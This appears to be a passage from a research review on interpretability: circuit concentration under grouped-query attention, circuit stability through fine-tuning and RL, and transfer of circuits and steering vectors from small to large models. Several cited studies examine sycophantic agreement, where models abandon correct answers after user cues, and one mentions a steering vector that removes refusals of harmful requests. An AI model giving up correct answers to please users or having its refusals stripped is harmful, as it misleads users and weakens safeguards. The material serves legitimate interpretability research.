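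where $d$ is the size of a head and $r$ is the number of heads in each group. The heads in a group can attend to different places, but they have the same information to copy. The purpose is to save memory, since the model has fewer keys and values to store while it writes.

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that grouped-query attention makes circuits much more concentrated and matters more than model size. The study compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which uses this design. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%.

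| Model | Query heads per group | IOI logit difference before ablation | Ablations, IOI | Ablations, induction | Ablations, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 1 | 0.29 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1 | 0.41 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 0.39 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.79 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

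The factual-recall column uses only facts that all three models in a family know. The two halves of the table count different things, so the large apparent difference between the families is not a like-for-like comparison. One ablation in Pythia removes one head, while one in Qwen2.5 removes a shared set of values, which disables six or seven query heads at once. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads for IOI are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which share one set of values, so they are the same ablation listed five times.

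The comparison between Pythia-1.4b and Qwen2.5-1.5B changes if we count the query heads removed instead of the ablations. On IOI, Pythia-1.4b loses 80% of its performance when two heads are removed, while the single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B removes six. On induction, Pythia-1.4b needs 22 of its 384 heads removed for the same loss, while six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could remove as many as 36 of its 336. The gap in factual recall is too large to be explained by the number of heads each ablation removes.

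A second problem is that the heads whose ablation does the most damage may not belong to a circuit for any particular task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, these heads are in layer 0, the first layer, and the same group is the most important one for both IOI and factual recall. Disabling a quarter or half of the first layer's attention could easily disrupt every later layer. Venkatesh found that ablating randomly chosen heads in the middle layers caused no damage, but this doesn't test whether the layer 0 group is needed for everything. Measuring how ablating that group affects performance on ordinary text would test this.

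Venkatesh reports that the important heads in Qwen2.5 are the same for easy and hard facts, whereas those in Pythia change, and suggests that circuits in models like Qwen2.5 would be more reliable for safety monitoring. General damage would also explain the stability in Qwen2.5, because a group of heads that every prompt depends on would look equally stable. Monitoring such a group would reveal nothing about factual recall. In Pythia, the choice of facts matters a great deal. Pythia-6.9b needs 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models recall, but only four on the larger set that it recalls.

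The Pythia scores are also surprisingly low. A logit difference of 0.29 makes the correct name only about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, whereas Dahiya and Blondin measured 3.79 for the same model, which makes it about 44 times as probable. On the induction test, Pythia-160m did much worse than random guessing. Venkatesh concludes that it has no measurable induction circuit, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in it. The prompts behind these low scores may not have activated the circuits that other researchers have studied.

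### Is there a sudden change in Qwen2.5?

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in factual recall between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ablating all of layer 0 lowers accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the largest model. The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model and layer 0 of the other two. For IOI, the most important head moves from layer 23, the last layer, to layer 0.

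The models clearly differ, but three sizes are too few to show that the change is sudden. With no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, a gradual shift would look the same. The paper is also inconsistent about how many ablations the smallest model needs, giving eight in one place and one in another. Each size has only one training run, and in Pythia, changing only the seed can move the leading head for a task to a different layer.

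If the result holds, it counts against the idea that a circuit recurs at the same relative depth in larger models, since anyone using the smallest Qwen2.5 model as a guide would look at the wrong end of the larger ones. Pythia's leading IOI head moves much less. It is in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32, which is between half and two-thirds of the way through each model.

As Venkatesh acknowledges, the study can't show that attention is the cause, because the two families also differ in training text, tokenizers and training settings. For the factual prompts, Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. Separating these causes would require two models trained identically except that one used grouped-query attention. An easier first step would be to ablate Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven and Qwen2.5's query heads one at a time, to make the ablations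 comparable across families.

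## Do circuits survive fine-tuning and continued pretraining?

Developers train most language models further after pretraining and before release. In continued pretraining, the model goes on predicting text, usually from a new source. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, and in reinforcement learning (RL), it learns to give answers that earn higher rewards. All three start from the pretrained weights, so head (8, 4) is the same head before and after, and researchers can compare circuits head by head.

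A circuit could survive fine-tuning or continued pretraining in two senses. It might still do the task when a researcher disables the rest of the tuned model, or the tuned model might still depend on it. Suppose three attention heads copy a name in the base model, and after fine-tuning three other heads copy it too. The original three still work in isolation, but removing them from the full model might not reduce its performance on the task.

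### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how models track which box holds which object. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", and ends with "Box F contains the", where the right answer is "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

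Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, answers 66% of the box questions correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, answer 82% correctly, although neither was trained on the box questions. Goat-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, while FLoat-7B's fine-tuning changed all the weights.

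Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head once for each position in the prompt where it acts. Five structure-reader heads collect information at the first "F", in the description of the box's contents. At the second "F", 20 position-detector heads use this information to compute the object's position in the list. Seven position-transmitter heads carry that position to the end of the prompt, where 40 value-fetcher heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

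The evidence that these heads carry a position comes from moving their output from one prompt to another. The researchers took the output from a prompt that asks about the third box and inserted it into a run on a different prompt that asks about the first. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. The heads had the same function in the fine-tuned models.

To test whether the circuit still works after fine-tuning, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average.

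| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit only | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

The old circuit clearly still works, but the last column overstates how complete it is. The old heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points of accuracy gained from arithmetic training. The test also left every MLP intact, so it can't show whether the MLPs' role in the task changed.

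A new search in Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 in the same roles. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components. But path patching only ranks heads, so the researchers had to choose how many to start from before pruning. They chose 90 for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B, which explains some of the difference in circuit size. Goat-7B's circuit also scores 77% when run alone in Llama-7B, higher than the full Llama-7B model. Apparently, many of the "added" heads could already help before fine-tuning, while heads outside the circuit interfered.

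### Which step improved?

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find the source of the gain. They ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same prompt, then replaced the output of chosen heads in Llama-7B with that of the same heads in Goat-7B. This swap can help Llama-7B only if the two models still encode information similarly, which fine-tuning might have prevented.

Patching the value-fetcher heads alone raised Llama-7B to the level of the tuned model, and patching the position-transmitter heads gave a smaller but substantial gain. The results were the same with FLoat-7B. Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the value-fetcher heads getting better at using the position to retrieve the object.

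I would expect the last step of any chain to do well in this test, however.

Goat-7B's value-fetcher heads receive the output of all the earlier steps, so their activations already include any improvement in the position information. The gain from the transmitters suggests that at least part of the improvement arises before the value-fetchers. The patched heads also came from Goat-7B's larger circuit, so many of them were not value-fetchers in the original circuit.

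Nobody has reported removing the original 72 heads from Goat-7B to test whether it still depends on them. Prakash and colleagues removed groups of heads from the full models, but used each model's own circuit. Removing the value-fetcher heads lowered accuracy from 66% to 19% in Llama-7B and from 82% to 41% in Goat-7B. A small drop after removing the original 72 heads wouldn't prove that Goat-7B had stopped using them, because Ahmad and colleagues found that other components respond to an ablation in both base and instruction-tuned models.

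### Learning something the base model can't do

Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning, whereas *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks on which the base model does poorly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. Fine-tuning Pythia-1.4b with LoRA raised its accuracy from 18% to as much as 81% on sums with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on number sequences.

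One study extracted a circuit with EAP-IG before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it, keeping 5% of the edges each time. Relative to the size of the initial circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers. Training all the weights gave a similar pattern.

Some of the gap between edges and nodes follows from how circuits are built. Pythia-1.4b has roughly 230,000 edges among 408 nodes, so a 5% circuit has about 28 edges per node, and a node can lose most of them and still be in the circuit. The starting circuit is also an odd reference point, because it reproduces the behaviour of a model that gets most of these sums wrong. New edges would be expected when the model starts giving different answers.

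The changed edges seem to mark where learning happens. When the researchers gave extra trainable capacity to the five layers with the most edge changes, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. But they never ran the old circuit inside the tuned model or removed it, so their results don't show whether the circuit still works there or whether the model still relies on it.

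Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, came closer to the first. They continued pretraining GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies, so the models had to learn new facts such as where a fictional person was born. They measured how concentrated each circuit was by the entropy of its edges' shares of the circuit's total importance, which is lower when a few edges dominate. This entropy is the logarithm of the participation ratio that Xu used for heads, computed here for edges.

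Entropy fell quickly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the other two models, and more slowly after that. Ou and colleagues call the first stage formation and the second optimisation. During formation in the GPT-2 models, heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt appeared in the middle and later layers, while heads that respond to the type of fact became less common. During optimisation, the circuit's connections were more stable but performance rose quickly. The researchers think the earlier layers were then building richer representations of each person.

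They also tested fixed sets of edges from different checkpoints throughout the training of GPT-2 small. None of the sets improved during formation, but all of them improved during optimisation, even the set from before the new training began. Sets from after the turning point ended up 54% better on average than those from before it. The old circuits could therefore handle some of the new facts, though not as well as the new circuits. Each circuit contained about a quarter of GPT-2 small's edges, so any two would share many edges by chance. The study followed only the new facts, so it doesn't show what happened to circuits for facts the models already knew.

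### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests and mostly draws on abilities it already has. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. It reports that base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen and a Llama model shared 64% to 66% of their top-ranked edges. Circuits for low and high anchors within one model shared 66% to 71%, so tuning changed the ranking only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

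In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three pairs of base and tuned models on prompts that contradict what the models have learned. The tuned models were more likely to reject a brief false claim, but the researchers found the same circuit in both versions. They therefore believe tools calibrated on a base model should transfer directly to the tuned one.

Such tools might still need recalibration, because tuning can change how strongly a circuit acts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identified 189 heads in the base version of Qwen3-4B that carry the influence of worked examples in the prompt. In the instruction-tuned version, that influence was about 2.5 times as strong, and the same heads retained 79% of it, compared with all of it in the base model. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that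 the effect of the ten strongest early heads involved in agreeing with a user more than doubled after tuning.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best evidence that a tuned model still relies on the heads it used before tuning. The paper studies models that give up a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In three tuned models, resetting eight heads to the output they had without the cue restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of cases.

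Base models already followed such cues in plain text, but in chat format most of them rarely answered correctly in the first place. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained cues. It then followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads, chosen from Meta's own tuned version, reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into tuned models barely changed how often they followed cues. Tuning had mostly changed when the heads affected the answer, rather than those weights.

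A final stage of RL then made cues more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues took one pair of models from each of two training pipelines and swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the pre-RL and post-RL versions. The swap moved each version's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The swapped layers lie just below the heads that attend to the cued option, so RL seems to have changed the circuit's input. These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads mattered much less when models wrote free-form answers.

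RL may also disturb circuits less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant et al., 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on science questions, 68% of the original circuit's heads remained in the circuit after RL, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. But the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, so random circuits of the same sizes as the later ones would include 51% of those heads for RL and 46% for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised result is only six points above chance. RL reportedly started from the fine-tuned model, which would mean that dozens of lost heads rejoined the circuit. Without repeated extractions from one model, it is hard to tell how much of this change is noise.

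### Old skills and new ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, compared tasks that a model had already mastered with tasks it had not. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured how far each circuit moved by

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_e \left|I_{\text{before}}(e) - I_{\text{after}}(e)\right|$$

where $I(e)$ is the effect of intervening on edge $e$. Circuits for mastered tasks moved less, but still moved considerably, even when the model started with perfect accuracy. Attention changed more than the MLPs.

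This measure can't distinguish rewiring from strengthening. An edge whose effect doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 adds as much to the distance as one whose effect falls from 0.2 to zero. But Chen and colleagues report that many important components were replaced, so strengthening is unlikely to explain all of the distance.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also found changes on tasks the model had already mastered. Supervised fine-tuning raised average accuracy only from 99% to 100%, but in 23 of 32 cases it concentrated importance on fewer parts of the model. RL did the same in all ten cases, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports more varied activity after RL. The two papers use different measures, and *Circuit Condensation* cautions that rewards varied little in its RL runs, so neither result supports a general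 rule about RL.

An old circuit is therefore most likely to keep working when the model could already do the task and the new training targets something else, as with Vicuna-7B's conversations. Cue-following is the clearest case in which the tuned model also still relies on the old heads. Training directly on a task can reorganise its circuit even if the model had mastered it, and the largest changes come with tasks the model could not do before. For those tasks, studies have yet to test whether the tuned model still relies on the old circuit. A researcher could run Pythia-1.4b's original arithmetic circuit alone in the fine-tuned model, then remove it and count how many sums the model still gets right.

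## How well does a small model's circuit predict a larger model's?

Tigges and colleagues found name-mover heads at every Pythia size they searched, which is evidence that these heads recur across model sizes. But they had to search each model separately. Predicting a larger model's circuit would mean identifying its important parts before anyone looked for them, which is harder but would save researchers much of the work of searching.

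Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to make such predictions for attention heads and MLPs.

### From the small model's scores to the larger model's nodes

Their method starts with one importance score for each node in the small model, found with a version of EAP-IG that scores nodes instead of edges. Llama-3 1B has 528 nodes and Llama-3 3B has 700. A matrix $W$ converts the small model's scores $s_S$ into predicted scores for the larger model, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each of these into a value between 0 and 1:

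$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W, \qquad m = \sigma(\hat{s}_L)$$

The value $m_j$ determines how much of node $j$'s clean signal the larger model keeps. Its output becomes

$$m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

where the two activations come from a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Suppose two heads in the 1B model score 2 and 1, and $W$ connects both to one head in the 3B model with a weight of 1. The predicted score is 3 and $m_j$ is 0.95, so the head's output is 95% clean.

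Training adjusts $W$ to reduce

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{mixed}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_j m_j$$

where $V_L$ is the set of nodes in the larger model. The first term measures how far the larger model's predictions move when its nodes carry these mixed signals. The second penalises the average of the $m_j$, since $W$ could otherwise succeed by marking every node as important. Nobody has to find the larger model's circuit first, but training does require running the larger model on thousands of prompts. The method saves work only if researchers reuse the same $W$ for many tasks.

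The predicted scores rank the larger model's nodes. Shao and colleagues grade this ranking by keeping the top nodes clean, corrupting the rest, and measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. The grade is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If faithfulness stays at zero until half the nodes are included and then rises linearly to 1, the area is 0.25. An untrained $W$ gave an area of almost exactly 0.25 on nearly every task, so 0.25 is effectively the grade for failure. The area can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the whole model.

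The six tasks were IOI, simple multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on the test task itself, on a closely related task, or on all the other tasks. They compared the results with direct attribution, which runs the same scoring method on the larger model. The table gives average scores, which leave out addition for Qwen2.5.

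| Small model → larger model | Direct attribution | $W$ trained on the same task | $W$ trained on a related task | $W$ trained on all other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
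| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Only the last column really tests prediction, because a $W$ trained on the test task can learn the larger model's circuit directly, regardless of the small model's scores.

### How much of this is prediction?

From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the transferred rankings beat direct attribution, which mostly failed on the 3B model, scoring 0.28 on IOI, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction. Shao and colleagues suggest that small models give cleaner attribution scores, which $W$ can then carry over. But direct attribution also did poorly on the 1B model, where it averaged 0.31 and scored 0.25 on both arithmetic tasks. The 1B model's attribution scores for arithmetic didn't identify a working circuit even in that model. The rankings $W$ produced from them still reached 0.51 and 0.49 in the 3B model, so much of the useful information probably came from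 training $W$ on the 3B model.

The tasks also overlap. When addition is the test task, $W$ has still been trained on subtraction, and the multiple-choice questions have the same format as the science questions. IOI is the only task that doesn't closely resemble another, and on it the transferred ranking scored 0.31, barely above the 0.28 it scored when Shao and colleagues shuffled the small model's scores among its nodes.

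Shuffling the scores hurt the ranking more on most of the other tasks in this pair of models, which is evidence that the scores carry some information. In other pairs, shuffled scores sometimes did better than real ones. For example, from Llama-3 1B to 8B, with a different scoring method, shuffled scores reached 0.56 on IOI, while real scores reached at most 0.43. A more informative check would be to give $W$ the small model's scores for a different task. If the ranking stayed just as good, $W$ would only have learned which nodes in the larger model are useful in general.

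Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows, based on the ratio of the transferred score to the direct attribution score. On tasks that weren't used to train $W$, however, the 1B model's scores transferred about equally well to the 3B and 8B models (0.44 and 0.46). The ratio fell because direct attribution worked much better on the 8B model. Counting only the gain above 0.25, transfer from the 1B model to the 8B model achieved 44% of what direct attribution did, while transfer from the 3B model achieved only 27%, even though the 3B model is closer in size to the 8B.

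In Qwen2.5, the same calculation gives less than 10% for every pair. Other scoring methods transferred slightly better, but the best average was only 0.36. Shao and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 may organise its nodes differently or give noisier scores. Noise in the larger model's scores is unlikely to be the main problem, because direct attribution works very well on these models.

Pairing layers across model sizes by relative depth did no better than an untrained $W$ in the Llama-3 models. Replacing $W$ with a more flexible, nonlinear mapping raised the 1B-to-3B score from 0.38 to 0.50 on the training task but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks.

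The method also failed on IOI, the best-known circuit. In GPT-2 medium, direct attribution scored 1.42, but the ranking transferred from GPT-2 small scored 0.25. Training $W$ on 10,000 IOI prompts still gave only 0.22. $W$ could have learned the circuit from those prompts alone, so this looks like a failure of training and doesn't show that the two models have different circuits.

Even a perfect score would show only which nodes matter. The ranking could include the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads without distinguishing between them, and the chosen nodes need not form a connected circuit. To learn the algorithm, a researcher would still have to apply role tests and path patching to the larger model, though a reliable shortlist would reduce the work.

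### When can a small model stand in for a large one?

Researchers can learn about a larger model from a small one without predicting the larger model's individual heads. This assumes that the small model can do the task, that both models do it in the same way, and that any remaining differences don't affect the conclusion.

Researchers can easily check whether the small model can do the task. *Start Making Sense(s)* analyses attention heads in Pythia-410m partly because the model distinguishes word meanings nearly as well as Pythia-12b.

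Parameter count doesn't reliably show whether a model has a particular circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* studies prompts that label a dozen sentences "foo" or "bar" according to, for example, whether they describe something pleasant, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. Models that can do this have "reader" heads, which attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence and copy them. During training, OLMo-2 7B first learned to copy repeated labels, and its readers became selective later. OLMo-2 1B never developed readers and never learned the task. In another model family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same parts.

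If the small model can't do the task, it has no circuit for that task. A researcher can still study pieces that a larger model might use, such as copying, but can't learn from the small model how the larger one combines them. The pieces could even be misleading, since someone who knew only OLMo-2 1B might expect label copying to explain the 7B model's answers and miss the readers.

It is much harder to show that two models solve a task in the same way. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks that small models can learn, and that harder tasks may allow more algorithms. The best evidence for shared algorithms therefore comes from the tasks where models are most likely to share them.

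Two models can be equally accurate but use different circuits, as the clock and pizza networks showed for modular addition. A small model might do well on two-digit sums by memorising most of them, while a larger one adds the digits and carries. Their scores could be identical on common sums and differ only on rare or longer numbers.

Two models can also share a circuit but behave differently. In one version of the labelling task, the labels were real words with their meanings swapped, so sentences about animals were labelled "food". The model could answer based on either the examples or the labels' usual meanings. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the examples contributed 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the usual meanings contributed 2.2 to 2.7 nats in the opposite direction, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

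The same circuit contains "brake" heads, which lower the probability of the most recent label. Across four model sizes in one family, the more strongly these heads suppressed word meaning, the better the model followed the swapped labels. Earlier researchers had found this ability only in large models. Someone studying a small model could therefore describe the circuit's parts correctly but still predict the larger model's answer incorrectly.

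### Different claims need different evidence

The strength of the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim about the larger model.

| Claim about the larger model | Evidence needed from that model |
|---|---|
| It has heads with this role | a role test on its heads |
| It uses this algorithm | path patching between the steps, and prompts that separate rival algorithms |
| This particular head matters | ablation at the checkpoint in question, compared with ablation of random heads |
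| A safety intervention will work | trials of the intervention, including difficult cases and side effects |

A small model's circuit is most useful for suggesting which role to test for in a larger model, and least useful for predicting which head fills that role. Trott found that even changing the random seed could move the strongest previous-token head to another layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that three models of similar size use the same algorithm, but with different heads in each role.

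Sometimes a group of heads has a large effect even though no single head does. In the same paper, ablating any one of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B changed the gap between the right and wrong labels by at most 0.12 nats. Ablating 24 of the brake heads together widened the gap by 1.90 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by about 6.7. Ablating 24 random heads widened it by 0.12 nats.

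Claims about whole circuits also need to be checked against random ablations. In the final checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* ablated a circuit drawn from the top 30% of components for a multiple-choice task about colours. Accuracy fell from at least 93% to about 29%, but ablating random components of matching size also lowered it to between 38% and 63%. For circuits drawn from the top 10%, random ablation lowered accuracy just as much as ablating the circuit.

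*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares circuits in models with different architectures and about 1 billion parameters each. It warns that if the differences it found persist above 70 billion parameters, a circuit from Llama 3 70B wouldn't transfer to GPT-4 or Claude, and each model would need its own circuit search. This warning is an extrapolation from small models. The paper also suggests a weaker regularity, that models of the same architectural class build their circuits on the same type of head.

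### Safety interventions

*Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have to release small versions of their models. Its main technical claim is that safety interventions found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. Much of the direct evidence concerns steering vectors, which are fixed directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

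Steering vectors seem to transfer well within a model family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a map between the activations of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, then used it to move a vector that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The vector worked like one found in the receiving model, whether it was moved from 2B to 9B or from 9B to 2B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from Llama-3 1B and 3B into the 8B model, where most had effects similar to the originals. *Position* appears to cite this experiment as reproducing the 8B model's full response curves, which is a stronger claim than *Shared Global and Local Geometry* makes.

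Transfer can also work across a much larger gap in model size. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced their expressions of doubt at every tested size up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers had to fit a map for each larger model and tune the strength of the intervention.

They also tried to transfer a tool that describes the small model's internal states in words and rebuilds the states from those descriptions, but it transferred less well than the intervention did. The rebuilt states captured 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model and 33% to 39% in the 8B and 30B models.

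Successful steering doesn't show that two models share a circuit. The added direction can affect any later component that responds to it, and the map between the models comes from the larger model's activations. An average effect also isn't enough for a safeguard. Each point in the Gemma comparison averages 15 samples, and 15 successes out of 15 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 18%. A failure rate that high may not matter for a demonstration that removes refusals, but it would matter for a defence that people relied on to prevent harm.

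### The largest models traced through training

By late 2026, researchers had traced circuits across pretraining checkpoints in models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The evidence at that size is less complete than for smaller models.

| Model | What researchers followed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | whole circuits for four tasks | edge scores and role tests, plus path patching for IOI |
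| Pythia-6.9b and OLMo-2 7B | heads that copy tokens or whole words | causal copying scores and attention scores |
| OLMo-7B | components involved in factual recall | contributions to the prediction, without ablation |
| OLMo-2 7B | the main parts of the labelling circuit | the order in which the parts appeared |

Tigges and colleagues produced the Pythia-2.8b results, Feucht and colleagues followed the copying heads, and Hakimi and colleagues studied factual recall. The labelling results come from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Only Tigges and colleagues both extracted a new circuit at each checkpoint and measured the links between the steps of an algorithm.

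*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines 20 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, up to about 10 trillion training tokens, more than 30 times Pythia's 300 billion. It mainly uses probing, which measures what information a simple classifier can read from the activations. Probing can't show which components use that information, though the study also includes some causal tracing.

Public checkpoints exist for larger models, including Pythia-12b and OLMo-2 13B, which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) lists. Tigges and colleagues did not extract circuits from Pythia-12b, and the Chinchilla study examined a 70-billion-parameter model only after training had finished.
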